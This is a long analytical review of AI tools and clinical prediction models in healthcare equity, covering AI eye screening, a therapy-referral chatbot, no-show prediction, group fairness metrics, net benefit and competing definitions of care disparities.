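Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, pooled six studies, including ACCESS, RAIDERS and the Johns Hopkins clinics, and found that AI assessment raised the odds of follow-up by 89%. This figure is unreliable because it combines two different steps, attendance at routine screening and attendance at an eye hospital after a positive result. The pooled odds ratio of 1.89 is also lower than the separate ratios for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), although an average of the two should lie between them.

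One of the six studies took place at a primary care clinic for low-income patients in St Louis. Follow-up there was 55.4% among 92 patients with AI screening and 18.7% among 974 without it. That is a large difference in a population that often goes without care, but the study did not assign patients at random.

### Self-referral chatbots for talking therapy

NHS Talking Therapies treats anxiety and depression in England, and most of its patients refer themselves. Limbic Access is a chatbot on a service's website that takes people through the referral, collecting their contact details and answers to standard symptom questionnaires. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) compared referrals at 14 services that introduced the chatbot with referrals at 14 similar services that used web forms, in roughly the three months before and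 after each launch.

Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 at the services with the chatbot, and from 30,425 to 32,240 at the others, according to *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, The Mental Elf's independent review of the published study. These are increases of 17.5% and 6.0%. The study reports the first increase as 15%, which is the result of dividing by the later total instead of the earlier one.

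Some minority groups had larger increases. Referrals of Asian patients rose by 39% at the chatbot services and 8% at the others, and referrals of Black patients rose by 40% and 4%. Referrals of non-binary patients rose by 179% at the chatbot services (235% in the preprint) and fell by 5% at the others. These gains matter because self-referral had not worked equally well for all groups. In South London, *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that Black African and Asian patients were about a third less likely than White British patients to have referred themselves rather than come through a GP.

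A percentage increase doesn't show whether a group's referrals now match its need, however. That would require a comparison like the one in Southwark.

Habicht and colleagues reported results by gender, sexuality and ethnicity but not by socio-economic position. Talking therapy records can include at least an area-level measure of it. *The early impact of COVID-19 on primary care psychological therapy services* used 171,823 referrals with deprivation scores, so comparing the chatbot's results by deprivation looks feasible.

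The study also counted about 14,000 additional referrals, which it describes as patients who "found their way into treatment". A referred person still has to wait for an assessment and then, if the service accepts them, for therapy. The share of people who got an assessment did not fall after the chatbot arrived, which is reassuring. Five of the six authors work for the chatbot's maker and hold shares in it, and the sixth is its paid consultant.

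Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, welcomes the increase in referrals but cautions that it may only move the bottleneck to a later stage if the number of therapists stays the same. Sin adds that online self-referral misses some of the people most in need, including those who are poor or lack the skills or means to use the internet.

The NHS now has a stricter measure of access than referrals. According to *Committee discussion*, part of a 2025 assessment by England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), clinical experts said the key number is how many people have an assessment and then a course of treatment. About 670,000 people a year do, or 13% of those with anxiety or depression in the community. By this measure, a chatbot that doubled referrals without adding any treatment would not have improved access.

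NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allows services to use Limbic Access and a similar tool, Wysa, while researchers gather more evidence. Most of the existing evidence came from the companies that make the tools or from authors affiliated with them. The committee asked for studies comparing people who use the tools with people who take other routes into care.

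### Predicting missed appointments

A model can also affect access by predicting who will miss an appointment. Clinics lose time when patients don't come, so some book two patients into a slot where they expect an absence. Suppose a model correctly predicts that Southside patients miss 40% of appointments and Northside patients 10%. The clinic gives each Northside patient their own 20-minute slot and books Southside patients two to a slot.

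The clinic gains because a paired slot is empty only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) instead of 40%. But a Southside patient who turns up will find the other patient there 60% of the time and will have to wait 20 minutes in half of those cases, which makes the average wait 6 minutes. Northside patients don't have to wait for another patient. The clinic has therefore made access worse for Southside patients, even though the model's predictions are equally accurate for both districts. If long waits discourage Southside patients from coming back, the model will predict more absences next year and the clinic will double-book them more often.

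The same prediction could prompt a clinic to call with a reminder, help with transport or offer an evening appointment. In Pennsylvania, patients who had missed more of their other medical appointments were more likely to miss their eye follow-up, so such a model could find people who need that help. An evaluation of a booking model should report waiting times for each group as well as the share of slots filled.

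### Who gets the tool

Access to an AI tool is different from access to care, and evaluations of accuracy don't measure it. For example, a screening tool could have a sensitivity of 90% in both districts even if most Southside clinics can't afford it.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 100 | 200 |
| Registered with a clinic that has the tool | 90 | 60 |
| Tested with it | 72 | 36 |
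| Correctly flagged | 65 | 32 |

The tool finds 65% of ill people in Northside and 16% in Southside. An audit limited to tested patients would miss this gap, so an evaluator has to start from everyone who is ill.

The table also helps show what would narrow the gap. If Southside's few equipped clinics tested 80% of their ill patients, as Northside's do, the tool would find 22% of ill people in the district. If every Southside clinic had the tool and tested 60%, as the equipped ones do now, the tool would find 54%.

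There is some evidence that deployment is unequal. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that use of autonomous eye screening in the United States has grown quickly, but under-resourced clinics serving racial minorities, rural areas and low-income communities lag behind. Johns Hopkins was an exception. Patients at its AI clinics had an average household income of $63,400 in 2019, compared with $90,200 at its other clinics, and were twice as likely to live in the most deprived neighbourhoods. Part of the system's benefit to poorer patients therefore came from where it was installed. If the richer clinics had received it first, the same software might have widened the gap between richer and poorer patients.

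*Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* (Diaz, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a trial in US health centres that serve medically underserved patients. The trial combines AI screening with patient education and immediate transfer of the results to the patient's health record.

When patients use a tool themselves, access also depends on what they have at home. The NICE committee heard that some people have no smartphone or computer, that chatbots may misunderstand people who speak English as an additional language, and that people facing domestic violence or insecure housing may avoid digital services for fear that others will find out. Willingness may also vary with socio-economic position. *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* reports a US survey of 329 people in which 67% agreed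 to use a mental health chatbot. The rate was higher among people who had insurance or a job.

The committee concluded that the chatbot is unlikely to disadvantage anyone as long as services keep their other referral routes open. That is probably right for the referral itself, but therapy places are limited. If the chatbot brings in more people who are comfortable online, those who phone or go through a GP may still wait longer for treatment.

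## Quality: equal accuracy and equal usefulness for each group

Patients who reach a clinic that uses a prediction model can still get worse care if the model works less well for people like them. Doctors in Europe use SCORE2, for example, to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reports that SCORE2 underperforms for people of low socio-economic status in the Netherlands. Most fairness testing looks for such differences, on the principle that a model should serve everyone who reaches it equally well. But "equally well" has several definitions, and a model usually can't satisfy all of them.

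### Six group fairness metrics

In the formulas below, A is the patient's group (here, the district) and S is the model's risk score. Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the patient and 0 otherwise. Y is the label, which is 1 if the patient's record shows the disease and 0 if it doesn't. P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A) is the probability that the model flags a patient in group A whose record shows the disease.

| Metric | What must be the same in every group | Formula |
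|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A) |
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A) |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A) and P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 0, A) |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A) |
| Calibration within groups | Match between predicted risk and the rate of disease | P(Y = 1 ∣ S = s, A) = s, for every score s |
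| Equal AUROC | Chance that an ill patient scores higher than a healthy one | P(S of ill patient > S of healthy patient ∣ both in A) |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) defines equalised odds as equal AUROC, but equal AUROC is a weaker condition. Two curves can have the same area under them but different shapes, in which case the groups' error rates differ at many thresholds.

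AUROC also ignores the size of the scores. If a developer halved every Southside patient's score, the ranking of patients within Southside would stay the same, and so would its AUROC, but many ill people would fall below the threshold. *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder case in Ontario. Its model, built from the records of 1.3 million patients, ranked patients acceptably in all the groups compared, so an audit of AUROC alone would have missed the differences in calibration between groups. Correcting the model for bias narrowed those differences, especially between people from the areas with the least stable housing and everyone else.

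Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) report in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* that a Stanford model for predicting readmission within 30 days had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. But its average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the actual rate, around 5%, in every racial and ethnic group. The model therefore estimated the average risk for Black patients roughly correctly, but was worse at identifying which of them would be readmitted than it was for Asian patients.

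### Whether to accept the recorded labels

Five of the six metrics compare the model's output with the label, so an error in the label can distort them. The sixth, demographic parity, uses only the output. Matos and colleagues advise evaluators to choose between the two kinds based on whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference. If the labels reflect an inequity that the model should not repeat, such as unequal access to care, a metric that doesn't use the labels is more appropriate.

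Suppose again that doctors have diagnosed every ill person in Northside but only half of those in Southside. A model flags 80 of the 100 diagnosed people in each district and none of the undiagnosed. Its recorded sensitivity is 80% in both districts, so it satisfies equal opportunity, but its true sensitivity in Southside is 40% because it flags only 80 of the 200 ill people there.

Demographic parity avoids this error but can penalise a good model. A perfect model would flag 100 people in Northside and 200 in Southside, and would fail the test. To pass with the same 300 flags, it would have to flag 50 healthy people in Northside and miss 50 ill people in Southside. Conditional statistical parity is a compromise. It compares flagging rates only among patients who are alike in some factor that justifies different rates, such as their other illnesses. But if the evaluator takes those illnesses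 from the same records, this measure has the same problem as the labels.

### Why the metrics conflict

Even with perfect labels, the metrics conflict. Suppose a model satisfies both equal opportunity (a sensitivity of 80% in each district) and predictive parity (a positive predictive value of 50% in each).

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 80 of 100 | 160 of 200 |
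| Healthy people flagged | 80 of 900 | 160 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 20% |

A healthy person in Southside is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in Northside, so the model violates equalised odds. The false positive rate follows from the other quantities:

False positive rate = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

Here PPV is the positive predictive value. Sensitivity times prevalence is the share of the population that the model correctly flags. Multiplying that share by (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, the number of false positives per true positive, gives the share that the model wrongly flags. Dividing the result by the healthy share of the population gives the false positive rate.

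The ratio of ill to well people, prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence), is 1/9 in Northside and 1/4 in Southside, and changing the model does not affect it. If sensitivity and positive predictive value are the same in both districts, the false positive rates must differ, unless the model never gives a false alarm or never finds an ill person. Retraining the model or moving its thresholds can only shift the difference to another metric. The table below keeps Northside's results fixed and shows three options for Southside.

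| Metrics made equal | Southside's sensitivity | Southside's positive predictive value | Southside's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and positive predictive value | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 80% | 69% | 8.9% |
| Positive predictive value and false positive rate | 36% | 50% | 8.9% |

Calibration conflicts with equalised odds for a similar reason. In a district with more disease, a calibrated model gives higher scores on average, including to some healthy people. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues explain in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022) that a model trained only to fit the data should be calibrated in each group if it has enough data and its inputs capture the differences between groups. The same model should violate demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity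 when the groups differ in risk.

In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) credit Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) with showing that many fairness criteria are incompatible. Neher and Wolfson conclude that the choice of metric depends on how a clinic will use the model, and they focus on calibration.

### Net benefit in each district

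An evaluator who has to choose between these metrics needs to know how much each kind of error matters. Net benefit makes this explicit by subtracting false positives from true positives, with a weight that depends on the decision threshold t:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

N is the number of patients. A threshold of 10% means accepting nine false positives for each true positive, so the weight is 1/9. The net benefit is 0.080 − 0.080 ÷ 9, or about 0.071, in Northside and 0.160 − 0.160 ÷ 9, or about 0.142, in Southside.

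| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the model's flags | 0.071 | 0.142 |
| Acting on everyone | 0 | 0.111 |
| Acting on nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Highest possible | 0.100 | 0.200 |

Southside's net benefit is twice as high because illness is twice as common there. The highest possible net benefit equals the prevalence, and the model achieves 71% of it in both districts, so the difference is not a sign of unfairness. A net benefit of 0.071 in both districts would be a much better reason for concern, because the model would then achieve only 36% of the maximum in Southside.

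The higher figure doesn't show that the model favours Southside either. Without a model, the best policy in Southside would be to act on everyone, and the model improves on that by only 0.031. In Northside, it improves on the best alternative by 0.071. Reports of net benefit by group should therefore include the net benefit of these simple alternatives.

Net benefit also leaves out the disease that each group starts with. If the health service did nothing, both districts would score 0, although Southside would have twice as many untreated people. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, restore this difference with a measure that they call subgroup net benefit:

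Subgroup net benefit = 1 − prevalence + λ × net benefit

λ is the treatment's effectiveness, from 0 if it is useless to 1 if it fully restores an ill person's health. A group scores 1 if the disease places no burden on it and 0 if everyone has the disease and nobody gets treatment. If λ is 0.5, the model raises Northside's score from 0.900 to 0.936 and Southside's from 0.800 to 0.871, which shrinks the gap from 0.100 to 0.064.

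Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to lung cancer screening, using data on 480,488 people from UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. They divided people into fifths by Townsend score, a British measure of deprivation, and offered a scan to anyone with a six-year risk above 1.5%. They set λ to 0.20, an estimate of how much screening reduces deaths from lung cancer. Compared with no screening, using a model to select people for scans raised the most deprived fifth's score by 5.0 points per 10,000 people (interval 4.2 to 5.8), from 9,933 to 9,938. The least deprived fifth's score rose from 9,975 to 9,976. The gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed from 42 points to 38.

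This is rare evidence on socio-economic position, and it suggests that an accurate model can narrow a gap without a fairness constraint. However, the model closed only about a tenth of the gap, and the result depends on the assumption that screening works equally well in every socio-economic fifth.

When the researchers limited scans to 3% of people, they could divide the scans in several efficient ways by setting different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. The choice among them changed the most deprived fifth's score by up to 4.2 points per 10,000, but the overall score by no more than 0.8. A health service short of scanners could therefore favour deprived patients with little loss in the overall score.

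### When the same net benefit is worth different amounts

Adding up net benefit across groups assumes that finding an ill person is worth the same in each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, give an example where it isn't. Two groups are the same size, and half of each has a disease that reduces quality of life from 100 to 34. Treatment raises it to 94 in the first group but only to 79 in the second. The harm of unnecessary treatment is also smaller in the second group, by the same proportion as the benefit, so the best threshold is 6.25% in both.

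The model finds 90% of ill people in the group that gains more from treatment and 98% in the other. Net benefit for the whole population slightly favours the model over treating everyone (0.469 versus 0.467), but average quality of life is slightly lower with the model (91.49 versus 91.50). The overall difference in quality of life is small because the model lowers it by about one point in the group that gains more from treatment and raises it by about one point in the other.

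Subgroup net benefit has the same weakness if untreated disease does more damage in one group than in another. This is plausible for poorer patients, who may have less money and help to cope with an illness. Wang and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit separately for each group. The overall figure could be misleading if the model does better than the alternative in one group and worse in another.

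### The case for judging a model by its decisions

A decision threshold should be the risk at which the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. Acting then helps people above the threshold on average and harms people below it, wherever they live. As Pfohl and colleagues argue, if a model is calibrated in every group and the benefits and harms of acting are the same across groups, a single threshold gives each group the most net benefit the model can provide. Using different thresholds to equalise error rates would then harm some people.

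*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues) illustrates this with a US lung cancer model and a recommended screening threshold of 2%.

| Group | Screened at 2% | Cancers missed at 2% | Threshold for equal screening rates | Threshold for equal shares of missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 13% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 10% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
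| Hispanic | 36% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 28% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Screening every group at the same rate would exclude Black people with a cancer risk between 2% and 2.6%, who would benefit from a scan on average. It would also include Hispanic and Asian people with risks as low as 1.2%, for whom the expected harm from false alarms and biopsies exceeds the benefit. Equalising the share of missed cancers causes the same two kinds of harm.

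Hoche and colleagues advise preferring metrics that prevalence doesn't affect, such as equal opportunity, when a disease is more common in some groups. This example also complicates that advice. Sensitivity, which equal opportunity compares across groups, doesn't depend directly on prevalence, but it does depend on how risk is spread within each group. Many Hispanic people who developed lung cancer had predicted risks just below 2%, so the model missed more of them without necessarily being wrong about their risk.

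The argument requires the model to be calibrated in each group, not just overall. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns a risk of 80% to 10 men and 40 women. In fact, 40% of the men and 90% of the women have the disease, which averages out at 80%. At a threshold of 50%, the clinic would treat all 10 men, although only 4 are ill, and the men would be better off if it treated none of them. A diabetes example in *Designing equitable algorithms* shows how common such errors can be. When a model ignored differences in risk between racial groups, nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients got one that was likely to do them more harm than good.

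### What happens when developers enforce parity

Developers can build a fairness metric into training by adding a penalty for differences between groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah tested this on three US databases, in 25 combinations of dataset, outcome and patient characteristic. The outcomes included death in hospital, a long stay and readmission, and the characteristics were race and ethnicity, sex and age. With few exceptions, heavier penalties for violating equal opportunity or equalised odds made the model perform worse for every group.

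Penalties for violating demographic parity also often reduced performance, but in the Stanford readmission model one of them raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. The researchers acknowledge that using penalties may overstate how much performance is lost in achieving parity, since a method that imposes parity as a strict constraint might achieve it with a smaller loss.

The 2022 study by Pfohl and colleagues also measured net benefit. It used insurance claims from 5.8 million Americans aged 40 to 75 to predict the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. Training methods that aimed for fairness typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a sensible choice of threshold. The same was true of methods that tried to improve results for the worst-served group instead of equalising results across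 groups.

The two studies are good evidence against enforcing equal error rates by default, but weaker evidence about poor patients, because neither compared groups by income or deprivation. The 2022 result also assumes that the labels are equally accurate in every group, that capacity doesn't restrict the threshold, and that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion. Each assumption could fail in Southside, where diagnoses may be missing and places scarce. A false alarm may also do more harm there, for example to a worker who loses a day's pay to attend a follow-up test. The better response to these problems is to correct the labels or choose thresholds that reflect the real harms, which equalising error rates would achieve only by luck.

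Later work has tested whether parity in predictions leads to parity in results. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two and recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. In 2022, its developers replaced race in the model with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. The new version came significantly closer to equal opportunity for Black and other children.

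It also changed many decisions. Of 112 Black children, 27 were newly recommended for a catheter and 7 no longer were. Yet the expected utility of the decisions, which Anderson and colleagues calculated from the costs of care, fell only from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

The effect on the gap in expected utility between the two groups is less clear. The gap fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068, which the study reports as not significant (p = 0.44). That p-value is hard to reconcile with the reported standard deviation of the change, 0.0027, which is only about a third of the change. The study shows that a large shift in equal opportunity can accompany a very small change in overall results, but it doesn't establish that the revision left the utility gap between the groups unchanged.

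Better overall performance doesn't guarantee equal usefulness either. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, retraining a model that predicts prolonged opioid use improved its overall performance. But the retrained model still underestimated the risk for patients who had already taken opioids, one of the groups that most need accurate predictions.

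### Minimum performance or parity

If equal error rates are a poor target, an alternative is to require a minimum level of performance in every group, which Matos and colleagues favour over pursuing parity at all costs. Hoche and colleagues describe a related choice between an egalitarian goal, which minimises the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups, and a maximin goal, which maximises performance for the worst-served group.

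Suppose a developer has two versions of a model with the same false positive rates. The first has a sensitivity of 90% in Northside and 80% in Southside, and the second has 78% in both. The second is better under the egalitarian goal, even though it misses 12 more ill people in Northside and 4 more in Southside than the first. The first is better under the maximin goal, and it is the only one that meets a required minimum sensitivity of 80%.

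Developers could set the minimum low enough for their model to pass. A minimum based on net benefit is harder to manipulate. It requires the model to do better in every group than either acting on everyone or acting on nobody. Suppose the model's sensitivity in Southside fell to 60%, with a positive predictive value still at 50%. Its net benefit there would be 0.107, which is higher than Northside's 0.071, but the model would fail because acting on everyone in Southside would give 0.111. This test sets only a lower limit, and clinicians and patients may reasonably ask for more.

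Supporters of parity can also argue that a tolerated gap between groups may grow. Matos and colleagues warn that groups that benefit less at first may be the first to suffer when a model's performance declines over time. This is a strong reason to keep measuring the gap after a model passes the minimum, but a weaker reason to force the gap to zero during training, since that can reduce performance for everyone from the start.

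The case for parity is stronger when treatment places are scarce. Suppose a clinic draws lots for treatment among the ill people the model has found. With the first version of the model, an ill person has a 90% chance of entering the draw in Northside and an 80% chance in Southside, which violates horizontal equity even though both districts meet the minimum. Reducing the model's sensitivity in Northside would shift places to Southside, but reserving some places for Southside would do the same without leaving more disease undetected.

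It is therefore better to require a minimum level of performance for each group before using a model, and to treat a gap between groups as a reason to investigate. Hoche and colleagues suggest considering how large the gap is, how many people it affects and how serious the consequences are. They also say that if a group is very small, correcting the model for it may do more harm than good overall, and that developers should instead document the weakness so that clinics can restrict the model's use. Such a restriction further disadvantages a group that already struggles to reach care, because it takes the tool away. The clinic then needs another way to find the people in that group who are ill.

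## Which differences in care count as unfair

One group of patients may get more treatment than another because it is sicker, because it can reach a clinic more easily, or because doctors treat it better. An analyst can estimate how much each reason contributes, but the data don't show which reasons justify the difference. Most people accept that sicker patients should get more treatment, but whether better-insured patients should also get more is a value judgment. The analyst has to make that judgment before calculating a disparity, because it determines which variables to adjust for.

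### Two versions of the Institute of Medicine definition

Much US research starts from the definition in *Unequal Treatment* (Smedley, Stith and Nelson, eds, 2002), a report by a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health. Congress had asked the committee to study racial and ethnic differences in care that known factors, such as ability to pay or insurance, did not explain. *Unequal Treatment* defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic gap in the quality of care that is "not due to access-related factors" (which include income and insurance), clinical need, patients' preferences or how appropriate the treatment is. If a Black patient goes without an operation because he can't pay for it, this definition does not count that as a disparity.

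By contrast, a diagram in the same report leaves out access because it assumes that minority and other patients have equal access. It divides the gap in their care into an acceptable part, due to clinical need, appropriateness and preferences, and a disparity, due to discrimination and the way health systems and laws operate.

Thomas McGuire, a health economist on the committee, later worked with Benjamin Cook, Alan Zaslavsky and others to turn the definition into a measure. McGuire, Alegria and colleagues (2006) adjusted only for differences in health status and preferences. If minority patients get less care because they are poorer or have worse insurance, the measure includes that shortfall in the disparity.

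Researchers confusingly call both versions the Institute of Medicine definition, so when a paper cites the Institute, it is worth checking whether its analysts adjusted for income and insurance. Cook, McGuire and Miranda (2007), in *Measuring Trends in Mental Health Care Disparities, 2000–2004*, even state that the committee's definition includes differences due to socio-economic factors and insurance, although its wording excludes them. Cook, McGuire and Zaslavsky (2012) more accurately describe the measure as a definition they proposed based on the report. Weissman, Betancourt and colleagues, in *Healthcare Disparities Measurement*, quote the committee's original wording but note that the phrase about access "has fallen out of favor with some groups".

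### One treatment gap, three figures

Suppose that 61% of patients from an ethnic majority get a treatment, compared with 45% of patients from a minority. Half of the minority patients are severely ill, compared with 30% of the majority patients. Only 50% of the minority patients have a good income and good insurance, compared with 80% of the majority patients. Within each group, severe illness is equally common among well-insured and poorly insured patients, and preferences are the same in both groups.

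| Patients | Majority treated | Minority treated |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill, good income and insurance | 85% | 80% |
| Mildly ill, good income and insurance | 65% | 60% |
| Severely ill, low income and poor insurance | 35% | 30% |
| Mildly ill, low income and poor insurance | 15% | 10% |

The raw gap is 16 percentage points. To adjust for illness, the analyst calculates what the minority's treatment rate would be if only 30% of its patients were severely ill, with their incomes and insurance unchanged. The rate falls from 45% to 41%, and the gap grows to 20 points, because the minority's greater illness had raised its treatment rate and hidden part of the shortfall. If the analyst also gives the minority the majority's mix of income and insurance, its rate rises to 56% and the gap shrinks to 5 points.

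The disparity is the 20-point gap under McGuire's measure and the 5-point gap under the committee's wording. The raw 16-point gap is not a disparity under either definition, because it mixes unequal treatment with differences in illness.

The 5-point figure is useful for checking whether a health service treats equally ill, equally insured patients alike. The 20-point figure is better for measuring health equity because it includes gaps in treatment due to poor insurance, which affect patients' health even when an analyst can explain them.

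### What the definitions do to real data

Cook, McGuire and Miranda applied McGuire's measure to mental health care, using a national survey of 67,581 US adults. They asked how much care Black or Hispanic adults would have used if they had the same mental health as White adults but kept their own incomes, education and insurance.

The researchers first modelled how health and social circumstances affect the use of care. They used only the health variables to give each person a score for need, then ranked people by that score within their own racial or ethnic group. Each Black or Hispanic person then received the score of the White person at the same rank. For example, the median Hispanic adult received the score of the median White adult. The model predicted how much care each person would use with the new score. The survey analysis had no measure of preferences, so the gap still included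 any effect of preferences.

| Gap with White adults in the share with any mental health spending | 2000–2001 | 2003–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Black adults, unadjusted | 8.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Black adults, adjusted for health | 5.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Hispanic adults, unadjusted | 7.1 points | 8.9 points |
| Hispanic adults, adjusted for health | 5.2 points | 6.8 points |

Adjusting for health narrowed these gaps, unlike the gap in the invented example, because Black and Hispanic adults had less measured need for mental health care. Adjustment also changed the conclusion about the trend. The adjusted gaps clearly widened between the two periods, by 1.1 points for Black adults and 1.6 for Hispanic adults. The unadjusted estimates grew by similar amounts but were too imprecise to rule out no change. At the time, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality used unadjusted comparisons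 in its annual disparities reports.

The results for total spending are less convincing. In 2003–2004, Black adults' unadjusted shortfall of $77 a year disappeared after adjustment, while Hispanic adults' shortfall rose from $111 to $184. A shortfall of $184 is about 90% of the White average of $206, but the study's discussion section reports a Hispanic shortfall of 58%.

The 2007 study did not calculate the gap that remains after also adjusting for income and insurance. *Comparing Methods of Racial and Ethnic Disparities Measurement across Different Settings* (Lê Cook, McGuire and Lock, 2010) compared McGuire's measure with that gap. It found that different ways of calculating the measure gave similar disparities, all larger than the gap. McGuire and colleagues had found the same in a survey of 9,585 people, and explained that their estimates were larger because they included the effects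 of factors such as income. The choice of definition therefore seems to matter more than the statistical method.

Researchers don't always explain that choice. *How should we measure and interpret racial and ethnic disparities in health care?* describes a study that used four approaches and got widely varying estimates. The study's abstract included only the most heavily adjusted estimates, without explanation.

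### When the groups are rich and poor

These studies compared racial and ethnic groups. The committee's wording does not work for socio-economic groups. Suppose the majority and minority in the example are instead two districts, Northside and Southside. Income and insurance account for 15 of the 20 points, so setting them aside would remove most of what the analyst wanted to measure. The disparity between the districts is therefore the full 20 points.

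If the analyst groups people by income instead of district, adjusting for income is impossible, because no rich and poor patients have the same income. Adjusting for insurance is possible, since some poor patients are well insured. But inadequate insurance is one of the main ways a low income reduces care, so the adjustment would hide part of the effect of being poor. Adjusting for race can cause a similar problem when comparing districts. If Southside has more Black patients and doctors treat them worse, the adjustment would remove the effect of that mistreatment from the gap between the districts.

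These adjustments are still useful for explaining a disparity once the analyst has measured it. If 15 of Southside's 20 points are associated with income and insurance, better insurance would probably help more than retraining doctors. The Institute of Medicine's *Designing a National Healthcare Disparities Report* recommends controlling for socio-economic status to find out how much racial gaps reflect social and economic circumstances. It adds that socio-economic status deserves attention in its own right.

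Weissman and colleagues advise against adjusting racial comparisons for socio-economic status in reports on the quality of care. They suggest showing results separately for each socio-economic group where the data allow. This keeps the racial gap visible and shows whether it is larger among poor patients.

### Allowable covariates

An analyst needs a principle for deciding which variables to adjust for. *The Target Study* (Jackson, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea of an allowable covariate, a characteristic that can differ between groups without making their outcomes inequitable. The test for whether a covariate is allowable depends on whether the outcome is care or health.

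For care, a covariate is allowable if it is a morally appropriate reason to give one person more than another. Clinical need is such a reason, but Jackson and colleagues treat socio-economic status as an inappropriate one. For health, a covariate is allowable if its uneven distribution does not contribute to the disadvantaged group's worse outcomes. Their example is age in a study of blood pressure control. If Black patients are younger on average, and older patients have worse control, a comparison that does not adjust for age understates the harm to Black patients from poor neighbourhoods and a lack of pharmacies.

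The words "not due to" in the committee's definition also have two readings. Cook and McGuire's method relies on a causal reading and predicts what would happen if minority patients' health changed. Jackson and colleagues prefer to compare people who are already alike. They imagine a study that samples patients from each group so that the allowable covariates have the same distribution in both, then follows those patients. For example, an analyst could take Southside patients at random and choose Northside patients to match them in age and severity of illness. This works only if Northside has patients of every age and severity found in the Southside sample.

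Matching Northside's patients to Southside's can give a different treatment gap from matching Southside's to Northside's. Suppose the gap is 40 points among severely ill patients and 10 points among the rest. The average gap is 19 points using Northside's patient mix, in which 30% are severely ill, and 25 points using Southside's, in which 50% are. Using Southside's mix gives more weight to what its patients experience, which is a good reason to choose it in an equity audit.

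*Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) lets analysts choose different allowable covariates for a treatment and for the health outcome it affects. An analyst might accept age and sex as reasons for differences in both, but blood pressure and diabetes only as reasons for differences in treatment. It also shows that several existing statistical methods are equivalent to particular choices of allowable covariates. An analyst who uses one of these methods by default therefore makes a value judgement, perhaps without realising it.

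### Refusals, illness caused by poverty, and shift work

Both versions of the Institute of Medicine definition allow differences in care that result from patients' preferences, but the committee counts a refusal as a preference only if the patient made it with a full and accurate understanding of the options. It warns that other refusals may be a source of disparity, and that mistrust, misunderstood instructions and poor past care can lead patients to refuse. A refusal code in a health record rarely shows which of these was the reason.

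A patient may also understand an operation and refuse it because the hospital treated her mother badly. Her choice is informed, so it passes the committee's test. The hospital should respect her decision but can still count the resulting gap as a problem it helped to cause. If refusals account for 3 points of a 20-point gap, an analyst could report the gap both with refusals (20 points) and without them (17 points). The difference may often be small. Smedley and colleagues report that minority patients refused treatment slightly more often than White patients in a few studies, but this did not fully explain the gaps in care. That evidence concerns race and ethnicity, so refusals might matter more or less among poor patients.

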